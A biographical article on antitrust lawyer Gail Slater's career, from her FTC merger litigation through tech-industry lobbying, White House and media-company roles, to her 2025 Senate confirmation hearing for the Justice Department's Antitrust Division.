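# Gail Slater's career: from FTC lawyer and technology lobbyist to head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division

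## Legal training and ten years at the Federal Trade Commission, to 2014

Abigail Slater, who goes by Gail, is an Irish-born competition lawyer who headed the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice from March 2025 to February 2026. The Division enforces US antitrust law, which prohibits monopolization, collusion between competitors, and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Before that, Slater spent nearly three decades working for a law firm, a regulator, a trade group, the White House, two media companies and a senator.

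The posts up to 2024 in the table come from Slater's *Questionnaire for Non-Judicial Nominees*, her sworn account to the Senate Judiciary Committee of her education, jobs, writings and cases. The years in office come from the Department of Justice's *Abigail Slater* (2026), an archived staff profile.

| Dates | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | Trainee solicitor | Freshfields (law firm) |
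| 1999–2004 | Associate, antitrust practice | Freshfields |
| 2004–2011 | Staff attorney | Federal Trade Commission |
| 2011–2014 | Attorney advisor to Commissioner Julie Brill | Federal Trade Commission |
| 2014–2018 | Vice president for legal and regulatory policy, later general counsel | Internet Association (trade group) |
| 2018–2019 | Special Assistant to the President for Economic Policy | National Economic Council, White House |
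| 2019–2022 | Senior vice president, policy and strategy | Fox Corporation |
| 2022–2023 | Vice president, public policy | Roku |
| 2024 | Economic policy adviser | Office of Senator JD Vance |
| From 2024 | Volunteer and consultant | Trump-Vance transition |
| March 2025–February 2026 | Assistant Attorney General for Antitrust | Department of Justice |
| Announced September 2026 | Partner | White & Case (law firm) |

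### How US antitrust enforcement works

Two federal agencies enforce antitrust law. The Antitrust Division is part of the Justice Department, answers to the Attorney General, and brings both civil and criminal cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is an independent agency led by a board of commissioners. It brings only civil cases, and also protects consumers against deceptive and unfair business practices. Either agency can investigate a merger. They agree on which one will take each deal, usually the one that knows the industry better, so the merging companies face one investigation.

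Most of Slater's work at the FTC rested on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. Because the statute says "may," the FTC has to show that a loss of competition is a sufficiently probable and imminent result of the deal, but not that it is certain, as Judge Collyer explained in *Federal Trade Commission v. CCC Holdings Inc* (2009), one of Slater's own cases.

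Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids separate companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. Section 2 forbids monopolization, which a company can commit alone. The FTC also has its own statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition", including conduct that would violate the Sherman Act.

Companies planning a large merger must notify the government beforehand under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act and wait while one of the agencies examines the deal. Staff lawyers demand documents and question executives, customers and rivals. After the merger review, the agency clears the deal, settles on conditions (often the sale of part of the business), or sues to stop it. An FTC merger suit typically involves two proceedings. An administrative law judge at the agency hears the full case, while a federal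 district court decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which would halt the merger until the agency has ruled on its legality. The injunction is often important because few deals can keep their financing in place through a long administrative trial.

### Dublin, Oxford and Freshfields

Slater studied law at University College Dublin from 1989 to 1993, including a year in Würzburg, Germany, and graduated with first-class honors and the class prize in jurisprudence. She earned a master's degree at Oxford in 1995. In 1997 she received a second master's, which she had begun at University College Dublin in 1993. By then she had also spent a year at the College of Law in Guildford, England, taking the practical course that graduates need to become solicitors, the English lawyers who advise clients directly.

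Slater joined Freshfields, a London firm with a large corporate practice, as a trainee in 1997. She listed corporate work, litigation and antitrust among her rotations, along with 18 months in the Brussels office. She qualified as a solicitor in 1999 and joined the firm's antitrust practice, working in London and then in Washington. Her clients were mostly corporations that wanted antitrust agencies to clear their mergers. In 2004 she was admitted to the New York bar and became a staff attorney at the FTC, which reviews mergers.

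### Merger investigations

In 2005, early in her time at the FTC, Slater was lead attorney on two merger investigations. One involved Synopsys and Nassda, both makers of software for designing computer chips. The other involved Pitney Bowes, a mailing-equipment company, and Firstlogic, which sold software for cleaning up address data. In 2006 she led the investigation of Brocade and McData, which made switches for data-storage networks. She did not tell the Senate committee how any of the three investigations ended. She also worked on what she described as dozens of non-public merger investigations, in which she interviewed witnesses, reviewed documents and conducted investigational hearings, where FTC staff take sworn testimony before any lawsuit is filed.

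Slater wrote that trial lawyers joined the FTC cases that were heading to court and handled most of the litigation, so her own experience "relates to work done outside the courtroom." She left blank the questionnaire's questions about how many cases she had tried to judgment. It also asked for the ten most significant litigated matters of her career, and she listed three, all from the FTC.

### Whole Foods and Wild Oats, 2007

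In February 2007 Whole Foods agreed to buy Wild Oats, a smaller chain of natural and organic supermarkets, in a deal the FTC valued at about $700 million. Slater was on the small team that investigated the deal. The team took depositions, oversaw document review, wrote the memos recommending a case to the commissioners, and prepared the complaint the FTC filed that June.

The FTC's theory depended on a narrow definition of the market. Its lawyers argued that "premium, natural, and organic supermarkets" formed a market separate from ordinary grocery stores, and that Whole Foods and Wild Oats were the two largest operators in it. In eighteen cities they were the only ones, so the merger would create local monopolies. The FTC had emails in which John Mackey, the chief executive of Whole Foods, suggested to colleagues that the deal was meant to eliminate a competitor. It also had an economist's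 analysis of how sales at one chain's stores changed when another supermarket opened nearby.

Economists test a proposed market by asking whether a company that controlled all of it could profit from a small but lasting price increase. If the increase would drive away enough shoppers to lose money, the market is too narrow and must include the stores they would go to. The companies' economist, David Scheffman, calculated that enough customers would leave for conventional supermarkets to make the increase unprofitable. Rival supermarkets testified that they regarded Whole Foods and Wild Oats as critical competition, which also suggested that the market should include conventional supermarkets.

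Once the case was in court, Slater oversaw the evidence from outside companies, conducting and defending depositions. She later joined the group that wrote the proposed findings of fact and law, in which each side sets out for the judge what it believes it has proved.

Judge Paul Friedman refused the injunction on August 16, 2007, finding that the two chains competed with supermarkets generally. An appeals court declined to intervene while the FTC appealed, and Whole Foods completed the purchase on August 28. The FTC won its appeal eleven months later in *Federal Trade Commission v. Whole Foods Market, Inc* (2008), but there was no majority opinion because Judges Brown and Tatel ruled for it for separate reasons. Judge Kavanaugh dissented. Brown held that Friedman had made a legal error by looking only at marginal customers, the ones who would switch first if prices rose. Committed customers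 who want a premium organic store can need protection too, Brown wrote, and there was strong evidence that the two chains competed for them.

Brown reversed "reluctantly" and wrote that the FTC had presented "at best, poorly explained evidence," but the opinion stated the standard for an injunction in terms favorable to the agency. A court weighs, on a sliding scale, the FTC's chance of success against the equities, meaning the public and private interests for and against a delay. The FTC will usually prevail if it raises serious and substantial questions about the merger that deserve a thorough investigation.

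By then Whole Foods had closed some Wild Oats stores, rebranded others and given up leases. After the FTC's win on appeal, Whole Foods agreed in a March 2009 settlement to sell the Wild Oats name and 32 stores, 19 of which were already closed. In its *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Orders to Aid Public Comment* (2009), the agency said the settlement provided relief in 17 of the 29 local markets in its complaint and conceded that the completed merger had made full relief harder to obtain. The FTC later approved buyers for the brand and for three of the stores, in Kansas City, Boulder and Portland, Maine.

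### CCC and Mitchell, 2009

The FTC did better in the next case on Slater's list, partly because of the Whole Foods appeal. CCC and Mitchell sold software that insurers and body shops used to estimate the cost of repairing damaged cars, and other software for valuing cars that were beyond repair. In April 2008 they agreed to a $1.4 billion merger. They and their one large rival, Audatex, together held about 99 percent of the market for repair estimates and more than 90 percent of the market for valuations. The FTC argued that reducing three competitors to two would let the merged company raise prices on its own and would also make it easier for the two remaining companies to coordinate.

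Slater worked on document discovery and on the findings of fact and law. Judge Rosemary Collyer held nine days of hearings in the case and received about 15 boxes of documents and nearly 300 pages of proposed findings from the parties.

Collyer granted the injunction on March 9, 2009, while calling the evidence "more complicated and uncertain" than the FTC had suggested. She did not accept the FTC economist's prediction that the merged company could raise prices on its own. The prediction assumed that Audatex was a distant third choice for many customers, but for insurers the economist had relied on statements from six out of roughly 300, and none of the six had said so. She relied instead on the concentration of the market and the difficulty of entering it, which together created a strong presumption against the deal. The companies promised savings of at least $48 million a year, but most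 of that depended on combining two software systems, which might take as long as ten years, and executives admitted that much of the money could go to shareholders or new products. Collyer concluded that the FTC had raised questions serious enough for an injunction under the Whole Foods standard.

The law firm Jones Day, in *FTC Wins First Preliminary Injunction in Merger Case Since 2002* (2009), saw the ruling as a sign that lower courts might be willing to rely on Whole Foods, whose value as precedent had been in doubt because no opinion had won a majority. May reported in *Estimation, Loss Valuation Providers Abandon Merger After FTC Wins Preliminary Injunction* (2009) that the companies gave up the merger on March 11. The deal had never closed, so no store closings or lost leases complicated the result.

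### Cephalon

The Cephalon case concerned patent settlements rather than a merger. Cephalon made Provigil, a drug for excessive sleepiness with US sales of more than $920 million in 2008. Its patent on the active compound had expired in 2001, leaving a narrower patent on the size of the drug's particles. Four companies applied to sell generic versions in December 2002, on the first day the rules allowed, and Cephalon sued all four for patent infringement. It settled with each of them in late 2005 and early 2006. Cephalon paid the companies, and they dropped their challenges and agreed to stay off the market until April 2012.

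Antitrust lawyers call this arrangement "pay for delay" or a reverse payment, because the patent holder pays the company it has accused of infringement. *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2009) alleged that Cephalon had shared its monopoly profits with would-be rivals to keep prices up, costing buyers hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Shortly after signing the settlements, Cephalon's chief executive said, "We were able to get six more years of patent protection." The settlements also shut out other generic makers, because the drug-approval rules generally made later applicants wait until six months after one of the first four began selling, or after an appeal court threw out the patent.

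Slater helped the litigation team handle an expert witness, a former pharmaceutical company employee who could discuss the agreements. Cephalon had mostly paid for drug ingredients and intellectual property under side deals signed with the settlements. The agreements were central to the case because the FTC had to show that these deals made no business sense except as payments not to compete.

Slater told the senators in her questionnaire that the FTC had accused Cephalon of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act by colluding with the four generic companies. The FTC's complaint named Cephalon as the only defendant and charged it under Section 5(a) of the FTC Act with willfully maintaining a monopoly. The law firm Wilson Sonsini observed that the original complaint alleged the components of a monopolization claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. CVS and Rite Aid (2009) did sue Cephalon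 and generic makers under Sections 1 and 2 over the same agreements. Slater's description fits the facts, which involved agreements between competitors, but she named the wrong statute for the FTC's suit. She also dated the case to 2010, although the FTC filed it in February 2008.

The litigation continued until 2015, the year after Slater left the agency. In 2011 Judge Mitchell Goldberg, ruling in a suit by another generic maker, held that the particle patent was invalid and that Cephalon had deceived the Patent Office to get it. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2013, in a different case, that reverse payments can violate antitrust law. Goldberg then ruled in *Federal Trade Commission v. Cephalon, Inc* (2014) that Cephalon could not use the strength of the patent or the uncertainty of the patent litigation as a defense against the FTC. In May 2015, days before the trial date, the FTC (2015)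 announced a settlement. Teva, which had bought Cephalon, would make $1.2 billion available to compensate purchasers and accept limits on its future patent settlements. Slater's work on the case had earned her the FTC's Chairman's Award in 2012.

### Commissioner Brill's office and the essays

In 2011, after seven years on investigations and litigation, Slater became an attorney advisor to Julie Brill, a Democratic commissioner. Each commissioner has a few such advisors, who read staff memos recommending cases, discuss them with the staff and the companies' lawyers, and advise the commissioner before a vote. Slater had helped write such memos on Whole Foods. Her new job was also broader, since commissioners vote on consumer protection and privacy as well as antitrust. Slater gave the Senate committee only her title and dates for these three years, without naming Brill or any particular matter,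 so Brill's votes are poor evidence of what Slater thought.

Between April 2011 and June 2014, Slater published eleven pieces in *The Regulatory Review*, a University of Pennsylvania law school publication. Two of the earliest were about the FTC's failure to block a merger between the laboratory companies LabCorp and Westcliff, and its report on pay-for-delay settlements. "Google, Microsoft, and Monopoly Probe: Does Attitude Mean Anything?" appeared between them, on April 15, 2011. Later subjects included the Apple e-books litigation, smartphone patents, patent trolls and a bill on the regulation of health apps. "The Costs and Benefits of Data Brokers", about the companies that collect and sell personal information, appeared on June 19, 2014.

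For *Concurrences*, a competition-law journal, she reviewed a book on the rivalry between Apple, Google and Microsoft in 2012 and wrote an overview of the leading US pay-for-delay cases in 2013. She also co-edited a volume of essays in honor of William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman. In 2014 she left the FTC for the Internet Association, where her daily work included patents and privacy, two subjects that recur in the *Regulatory Review* titles.

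## Work for internet companies, the White House, Fox and Roku, 2014 to 2023

### The Internet Association

Slater worked at the Internet Association, a Washington trade group that then represented about 40 internet companies. Its members included Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Netflix, according to Next TV's *Computer Cos. to Hill* (2017). Her work covered international trade, patents and privacy. Slater wrote in her Senate committee questionnaire that the job had made her a generalist and that this breadth had earned her a promotion to general counsel.

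She submitted comments for the association on music licensing, the "sharing economy" of companies that connect strangers to rent rooms or share rides, and the US government's plan to give up oversight of the internet's address system. She listed these filings and her testimony to Congress in the questionnaire "out of an abundance of caution," writing that they reflected "the member companies' consensus position" and not necessarily her own views.

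Slater also ran the association's amicus brief program. In these briefs, outsiders to a case tell a court how it should rule. Outside lawyers wrote them, and she did not argue before the Supreme Court. The four briefs she listed were all in patent cases. In one, the association supported Samsung, which was contesting how much of its profit it owed Apple for copying the design of the iPhone. In another, it defended a Patent Office procedure for canceling patents that should never have been granted. Internet companies are often sued over patents, so they had reason to want lower damages and a cheap way to challenge weak patents.

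On May 24, 2016, Slater testified for the association before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that was considering 17 bills on the FTC, her former employer. The agency's powers over privacy and data security were important to internet companies. Republicans had written 11 of the bills and Democrats six. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said there were too many to review thoroughly. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Criticizes GOP Bills to Gut the FTC* (2016) described the Republican bills as weakening the agency.

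The law firm Ropes & Gray (2016) reported that Edith Ramirez, the FTC's chairwoman, endorsed provisions that would expand the agency's authority and objected to others that would limit it or change its procedures. One bill would have written more of the FTC's policy on "unfair" business practices into law. Its sponsor, Markwayne Mullin, said it only clarified the existing standard. According to the U.S. House of Representatives hearing transcript, Ramirez replied that language about speculative harm could stop the FTC from acting before anyone was hurt, and she cited an old case about free razor blades that small children might have opened. Another bill would have required a full cost-benefit analysis before the agency commented on legislation, which Ramirez said its roughly 80 economists could not manage. A third would have let companies cite their compliance with FTC guidance as evidence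 that they had obeyed the law. Ramirez feared that this would amount to a safe harbor and lead the agency to publish less guidance.

The hearing also touched on net neutrality, the principle that broadband providers should treat all lawful internet traffic alike. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had barred providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from charging websites for faster delivery. To do this, it classified broadband as a common carrier service, like the telephone. The FTC has no authority over common carriers, so Ramirez said it could no longer bring new cases against broadband providers like its pending one against AT&T for slowing customers' data.

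The Internet Association wanted to keep the FCC's net neutrality rules. Without them, a broadband provider could charge a video service such as Netflix for access to the provider's subscribers, or favor a video service it owned. The association made this case to the FCC in three filings in April, July and August 2017, all in Slater's name. That August she also published an article, "The FTC and Net Neutrality's Plan B." The FCC repealed the rules in December, which returned authority over broadband providers to the FTC.

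### The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act

Slater's most prominent appearance for the association was before the Senate Commerce Committee on September 19, 2017, to discuss the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA). The bill was a response to the classified advertising site Backpage. A Senate investigation had found that Backpage edited adult advertisements to conceal evidence of crimes, and that its executives knew the site facilitated the trafficking of minors.

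Backpage had often escaped liability because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from lawsuits and state charges over what their users post. The law does not protect sites from federal criminal charges or cover material they helped to create. California had filed 36 counts against Backpage. Xavier Becerra, the state's attorney general, told the U.S. Senate committee that a judge had thrown out the pimping charges because of Section 230, leaving only the conspiracy and money laundering charges.

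SESTA would have let states prosecute websites for conduct that violated federal sex trafficking law, and let victims sue the sites. It would also have widened the federal crime of participating in a trafficking venture to include "knowing conduct" that "assists, supports, or facilitates" trafficking.

Slater said the association supported the bill's goals and wanted Backpage brought to justice, but she opposed the bill as drafted. Her main objection, in the written *Testimony of Abigail Slater* (2017), was to the phrase "knowing conduct," which might require a site to know only that its users communicated with one another. Courts had defined "facilitate" as making something easier, so a prosecutor could charge a platform that did not know traffickers were using it to exchange coded messages.

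She also argued that the bill would discourage companies from looking for trafficking, because whatever they found could be used to show they knew about it. The companies she represented had helped build tools to find victims, including Spotlight, a program from the nonprofit Thorn that searches online advertisements for signs of trafficked children. By her account, Spotlight had helped identify more than 6,000 victims and 2,000 traffickers in one year. She predicted that the bill would lead to frivolous lawsuits and inconsistent state laws, and that criminal sites would move abroad. The Justice Department could already prosecute Backpage under federal law, and a grand jury in Phoenix was investigating it.

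Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor who testified on his own behalf, made a similar argument about incentives. He said that before Section 230, lawyers advised websites either to screen everything their users posted or to do as little as possible, so that nobody could accuse them of knowing about illegal material. He argued that SESTA would make websites face that choice again.

Becerra answered that the bill covered only sex trafficking and that prosecutors would still have to prove criminal intent. Yiota Souras, general counsel of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, said a site would have to do more than receive notice of a problem. About 73 percent of the public's reports of child sex trafficking to her organization involved a Backpage advertisement. She expected other sites to take over Backpage's business unless Congress changed the law.

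Slater had a point about the wording, since "knowing" described the conduct and not the trafficking. Becerra's answer about criminal intent also did not address civil suits, which victims could bring against a business that benefited from a venture it "should have known" was engaged in trafficking. But Slater's warning about unpredictable state laws was weaker, because the bill allowed state cases only over conduct that already violated federal law. She also overstated the danger when she wrote that SESTA would make companies liable for "all their ongoing work with law enforcement," since the rest of her testimony described only a risk of liability.

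Slater proposed that Congress require proof that a site knew it was assisting trafficking, and that it let victims sue online businesses that had acted with knowledge and intent. When Senator Roy Blunt asked whether she objected to reopening the courts to victims, she said the Internet Association would support an amendment allowing civil suits. The association said afterward that lawmakers and the industry had shown they were open to compromise.

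In November 2017 the association endorsed a revised bill that made a site liable only if it knowingly assisted, supported or facilitated a trafficking violation, much as Slater had asked. President Trump signed the final law in April 2018, when Slater was already working in his White House. It kept this wording and the provisions for state prosecutions and civil suits, and added a new crime of running a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

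Later events partly supported both sides. Federal agents seized Backpage five days before Trump signed the law, which showed that prosecutors could act without it, although they charged the site's executives with money laundering and facilitating prostitution, not trafficking. Craigslist had closed its personal ads in March, citing the risk of liability, and many of the sites that replaced Backpage operated from abroad. Both developments fit Slater's warnings. But federal prosecutors could not give victims a right to sue, which was one of the main reasons Souras had supported the bill.

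Slater remained interested in the problem after she left the job. When she filled out the questionnaire, she was on the boards of Enough Is Enough, which works to make the internet safer for children, and EdenSpring, which planned to build West Virginia's first shelter for trafficked women.

### The White House, 2018 to 2019

Slater moved to the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates the president's economic policy, in early 2018. She worked on technology, telecommunications and cybersecurity.

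In her account of the job, Slater described her work as "inter agency priorities" and named only one policy, the deployment of 5G mobile networks. That deployment needed a good deal of coordination because wireless companies wanted more radio spectrum, but the military and other federal agencies were using some of the most suitable frequencies. The Commerce Department manages the government's share of the spectrum, while the FCC, an independent agency, licenses the rest to companies. Slater did not say whether she influenced any particular auction or rule.

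The same is true of the administration's order on foreign telecommunications equipment. On May 15, 2019, Trump authorized the Commerce Department to block purchases of communications technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary if the technology posed a security risk. The order did not mention China or the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, but the department announced restrictions on Huawei the same day. Slater may have worked on earlier stages of the policy, but she did not mention it in the questionnaire, and news of her move to Fox came out about three weeks before Trump signed the order.

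Slater also spoke publicly about the administration's technology policy. She addressed venture capitalists on the subject in May 2018 and appeared at a *Washington Post* technology event that November. In February 2019 she spoke about the future of technology at the Meridian center for international diplomacy in Washington.

### Fox and Roku

In 2019 Slater joined Fox Corporation, a new company formed from the businesses left after Disney bought most of 21st Century Fox. Those businesses included Fox News, the Fox broadcast network and a group of local television stations. Fox competed with Google and Facebook for advertising, but it also needed the large platforms to reach its audience. People found its stories through Google and Facebook and watched its programs on apps that ran on Apple, Google and Amazon devices. Fox could therefore lose viewers or money if a platform changed its search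 rankings or app store terms.

Fox had a similar dispute with Roku, a much smaller company that makes streaming devices and the software that runs many smart televisions. In January 2020, days before Fox was to broadcast the Super Bowl, Roku told its customers it would remove Fox's apps because the companies' distribution agreement was about to expire. They reached a deal in time for the game. Slater went to work for Roku two years later.

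Roku depended on companies that competed with it. Google, Amazon and Apple sold streaming devices and also owned services that Roku's customers wanted, such as YouTube and Prime Video. In 2021 Roku accused Google of demanding special treatment for YouTube in Roku's search results as a condition of renewing their agreement. Google denied it. Roku stopped offering the YouTube TV app to new customers for several months, until the companies settled in December.

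Congress was then considering bills that dealt with this kind of dispute. Slater told the senators that she had been a registered lobbyist for Roku on digital privacy bills and on "the Big Tech digital competition bills" that came before the Judiciary Committee in the 117th Congress (January 2021 to January 2023). Two of the competition bills went furthest in the Senate.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have prohibited the largest platforms from unfairly favoring their own products over those of businesses that depended on the platforms, and from using those businesses' private data to compete with them. For example, a search engine could not have pushed a rival's service down the results to promote its own. The Open App Markets Act, aimed at Apple and Google, would have required them to let users install apps from outside their own stores and stopped them from forcing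 developers to use their payment systems.

Supporters of the bills said that antitrust suits took too long and that courts demanded too much proof. Opponents, including the large platforms, said the bills would weaken privacy and security and could force companies to withdraw features that customers liked. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved both bills in early 2022 with votes from both parties, but the full Senate voted on neither. Slater did not tell the committee what she had asked for on Roku's behalf. Roku had reason to want a rule against self-preferencing, which it could have used in its dispute with Google.

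### The 2020 article on AI policy

Slater continued to publish under her own name while at Fox. Her 2020 article in The Regulatory Review, *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?*, discussed ten principles that the White House had issued that January for federal agencies considering AI regulation. The principles called for public participation, cost-benefit analysis before any new rule, and attention to fairness, transparency and safety.

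Slater called them "a clear win" for permissionless innovation, which she defined as developing and selling products without a regulator's prior approval. The alternative was the precautionary principle, under which a new technology needs approval first. She thought the European Union might be moving in that direction, because the European Commission was reportedly considering a ban on facial recognition in public places.

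She took the case for slowing down seriously. She wrote that in "a parallel universe" the White House might have chosen a more populist approach because AI threatened blue-collar jobs in particular. She cited an Oxford estimate that automation could eliminate up to 47 percent of US jobs within a decade and an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimate that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk. The Oxford researchers had estimated how many jobs were technically vulnerable to automation, not how many would disappear. Slater acknowledged that such figures were speculative but said all the studies pointed toward job losses.

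Slater thought the administration had settled the matter by putting economic growth and national security first. She wrote that a hands-off policy should help the United States in its race with China, which was "no doubt an important consideration" for the officials involved. She had worked in that White House until the previous spring, and described the competition there between economic populists and conservatives who favored unimpeded innovation as "robust, even healthy." She explained the decision more than she argued for it, but did not object to the result.

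### Whether her views changed

Slater was speaking to Congress for Google, Amazon and Facebook seven years before Trump nominated her to run the Antitrust Division in December 2024. By the time of her nomination, both her supporters and her critics regarded her as an opponent of Big Tech. Trump said she would continue his first administration's fight against the companies' abuses. The libertarian magazine Reason called the nomination one sign of an "animus toward the tech industry" that could hold back AI.

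Her clients clearly changed, but it is harder to find a position that she reversed. The Internet Association work she listed in the questionnaire was mostly about liability, net neutrality, patents and the FTC's powers. None of it involved defending Google or Amazon against an antitrust suit, or opposing a bill like the ones she later handled for Roku. A lawyer could consistently believe that websites should not be liable for what their users post and that the largest ones should not favor their own products.

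The association's case for net neutrality resembled the case for the Big Tech bills. In 2017 its members wanted to stop broadband companies from using their control of the network to favor their own services. In 2022 Roku had reason to want the same restraint on Google, Amazon and Apple. In both cases Slater's clients depended on a more powerful company to reach their customers and stood to gain from a rule against discrimination, but by 2022 Google and Amazon had become the powerful companies. The similarity could reflect a settled belief of Slater's or simply the interests of the companies that employed her.

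Her signed articles are better evidence of her own views because the questionnaire's caveat did not apply to them, although she wrote many of them while working for companies with a stake in the subject. At the association she published "Why We Need Encryption Now More Than Ever" and an opinion piece titled "Ireland must fight the Apple tax case, and it must fight to win." The second appeared a week after the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. By the time of the AI article she had left the association, but she was still comfortable with light regulation of new technology. That position does not conflict with the Big Tech bills either, because they would have restricted how a few very large companies treated other businesses without requiring anyone to get approval for a new product.

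On October 12, 2023, *City Journal*, a magazine published by the conservative Manhattan Institute, ran Slater's article "Amazon's Threshold Issues." The FTC and 17 states had sued Amazon, a former member of the association, for monopolization about two weeks earlier. *The Regulatory Review* published her article "Why 'Big Data' is a Big Deal" on November 6. She had been writing about technology companies and monopoly since her years at the FTC, before she worked for either the association or its opponents.

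## Adviser to JD Vance, nomination and Senate confirmation, 2024 to 2025

### Vance's office

In 2024 Slater became economic policy adviser to JD Vance, a first-term Republican senator from Ohio. She also advised him on antitrust, according to Bloomberg's *Lina Khan's Replacement at FTC to Be Vetted by an Aide to Vance* (2024). In her Senate questionnaire she wrote only that the work mostly related to public policy, so it is hard to tell which of Vance's positions she helped form.

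Vance led the Republicans who wanted stronger antitrust enforcement, while the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups wanted less. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *Trump's Selection of Gail Slater to Lead Antitrust Division Provides Initial Insight* that Vance had called for the breakup of Google and criticized what he saw as censorship by large social media companies. He had also praised Lina Khan, the FTC chair under President Biden, for her aggressive stance on Big Tech. Khan was deeply unpopular with big business, and several billionaires had called for her removal during the 2024 campaign.

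Slater discussed her move to JD Vance's staff in a speech to the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks to the Ohio State University* (2025). She said that seniority matters a great deal in Washington and that people there had asked why she wanted to work for a freshman senator. She always replied, "Have you met JD Vance?" She also said it had not always been easy to be "a faithful Trump supporter" in the capital, but she did not describe her work for Vance. By the time of the speech, Vance was vice president and Slater served in the administration.

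### The transition and the search for an FTC chair

In October 2024, before the election, former officials told Communications Daily that Slater was in the running for FTC chair, although they expected the agency's two Republican commissioners to be considered first (*Vance Adviser Seen as a Potential Pick for Trump FTC*, 2024).

After Trump won, Slater joined the transition as a volunteer and consultant. On November 9 Bloomberg reported, citing people who knew of the discussions, that she was drawing up a shortlist for FTC chair. It included the commission's two Republican members, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, as well as Mark Meador, a former Justice Department attorney; Todd Zywicki, a law professor; and Alex Okuliar, who had helped lead the first Trump administration's investigation of Google. The lawyers Mark Paoletta and Will Levi led the transition's work on the Justice Department,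 including the Antitrust Division.

Makan Delrahim, who had run the Antitrust Division in Trump's first term, had also talked to the transition about the FTC job, according to Semafor's *Ex-Trump antitrust cop in touch with transition team about FTC job* (2024). Trump's Wall Street and corporate supporters wanted looser limits on mergers, while Vance represented the party's populists. Slater had connections to both groups. In NOTUS's *Lina Khan Is Probably Out at the FTC*, one critic of Khan said Slater would be the best choice because she shared Vance's populism but would move away from Khan's approach to mergers.

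On December 10 Trump chose Ferguson as chair and Meador for another seat on the commission (York, Rancour and colleagues, 2024, *Aggressive Enforcement Is Unlikely To Vanish Under Trump's Top Antitrust Officials*). Both had been on Slater's reported list. Senator Adam Schiff later wrote to her that she had "reportedly led" the search, and asked how she would work with Ferguson. She answered the question without confirming or denying the report, so the evidence for her role still comes mainly from anonymous sources.

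### The nomination and the letters of support

Trump announced Slater's nomination on social media on December 4. He wrote that Big Tech had "run wild for years" and had used its market power to crack down on smaller technology companies. MNI's *Trump Nominates Slater Assistant AG For Antitrust At DOJ* quoted him as saying he was "proud to fight these abuses in my First Term," when his administration started monopoly cases against Google and Facebook, now called Meta.

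In the announcement, Trump also promised business that the Division would enforce competition law "vigorously and FAIRLY," with clear rules that would help the country's "greatest companies" rather than stifle them. When senators asked about her approach, Slater repeatedly quoted the words about vigor, fairness and clear rules, but left out his attack on Big Tech.

Nine former heads of the Antitrust Division, appointed by presidents of both parties, wrote to senior members of the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2025 to support Slater's nomination. They called her "an outstanding antitrust lawyer and proven leader" in the letter, which MLex posted on January 21 (*Former US DOJ antitrust division leaders support Slater nomination*, 2025).

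A second letter, organized at the Foundation for American Innovation, followed on February 10. The foundation published it as *Coalition Letter in Support of Gail Slater's Nomination* (2025). Most of its 13 signers worked for conservative groups, such as Heritage Action and American Compass. Two came from groups that campaign against corporate concentration, the American Economic Liberties Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Swarztrauber, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Nomination Endorsement for Assistant Attorney General for the Antitrust Division*, wanted a capable lawyer to finish the cases against Google and Apple. They also argued that the United States needed competitive markets to keep its lead over China in artificial intelligence.

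The signers credited Slater with helping to shape White House policy on antitrust, 5G, cybersecurity, privacy and national security. Her questionnaire had mentioned only 5G. They cited the administration's published policies on 5G and cybersecurity, which do not show what she contributed.

### The hearing

The Judiciary Committee held a hearing on February 12, 2025, for Slater and Todd Blanche, the nominee for deputy attorney general, who had defended Trump in his criminal cases. Each senator had a single seven-minute round to question both nominees. *Grassley Opening Statement on the Nominations of Todd Blanche and Gail Slater* (2025) notes that Ferguson, by then FTC chairman, came to watch.

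Democrats were more worried about Blanche than about Slater. The passages Senator Dick Durbin's office highlighted in *Durbin Delivers Opening Statement During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2025) concerned Blanche, Attorney General Pam Bondi and political retribution at the Justice Department. The committee gave Slater "an easy time," according to Axios' *Trump's DOJ antitrust pick pledges to work on Big Tech cases* (2025).

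Slater compared antitrust enforcement to a "scalpel," meaning that it should be targeted, and stressed the need to find evidence of anticompetitive conduct. She said she would work with state attorneys general, who often join the Division's lawsuits. She also said it was her job to be the "lead advocate" for the Division's resources. The administration was then trying to shrink the federal workforce.

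She also told Senator Ted Cruz that market power could threaten free speech. A person could be "disappeared from the internet," she said, when only two platforms provided Americans with news. Many conservatives had the same complaint about social media companies, and it gave them a reason to support antitrust cases that had nothing to do with prices.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked about artificial intelligence. He was "extremely concerned" about what monopoly power in AI would mean for consumers, according to his office in *Hawley Questions Trump DOJ Antitrust Nominee on Antitrust Enforcement* (2025). Slater replied that she "didn't want to make a call yet" on whether AI's effect on the concentration of power was a problem. She was more definite about noncompete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival, and told Hawley that their growing use in concentrated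 industries was concerning. Hawley sent her no written questions, and no other senator's written questions mentioned AI.

### Pending cases

Thirteen senators sent questions for the record after the hearing. Many asked what Slater would do with the lawsuits she would inherit. A judge had ruled that Google illegally monopolized search, but had not yet decided on a remedy. A second case, over Google's advertising technology, was awaiting a ruling. The Division had also sued Apple in March 2024, accusing it of monopolizing smartphone markets.

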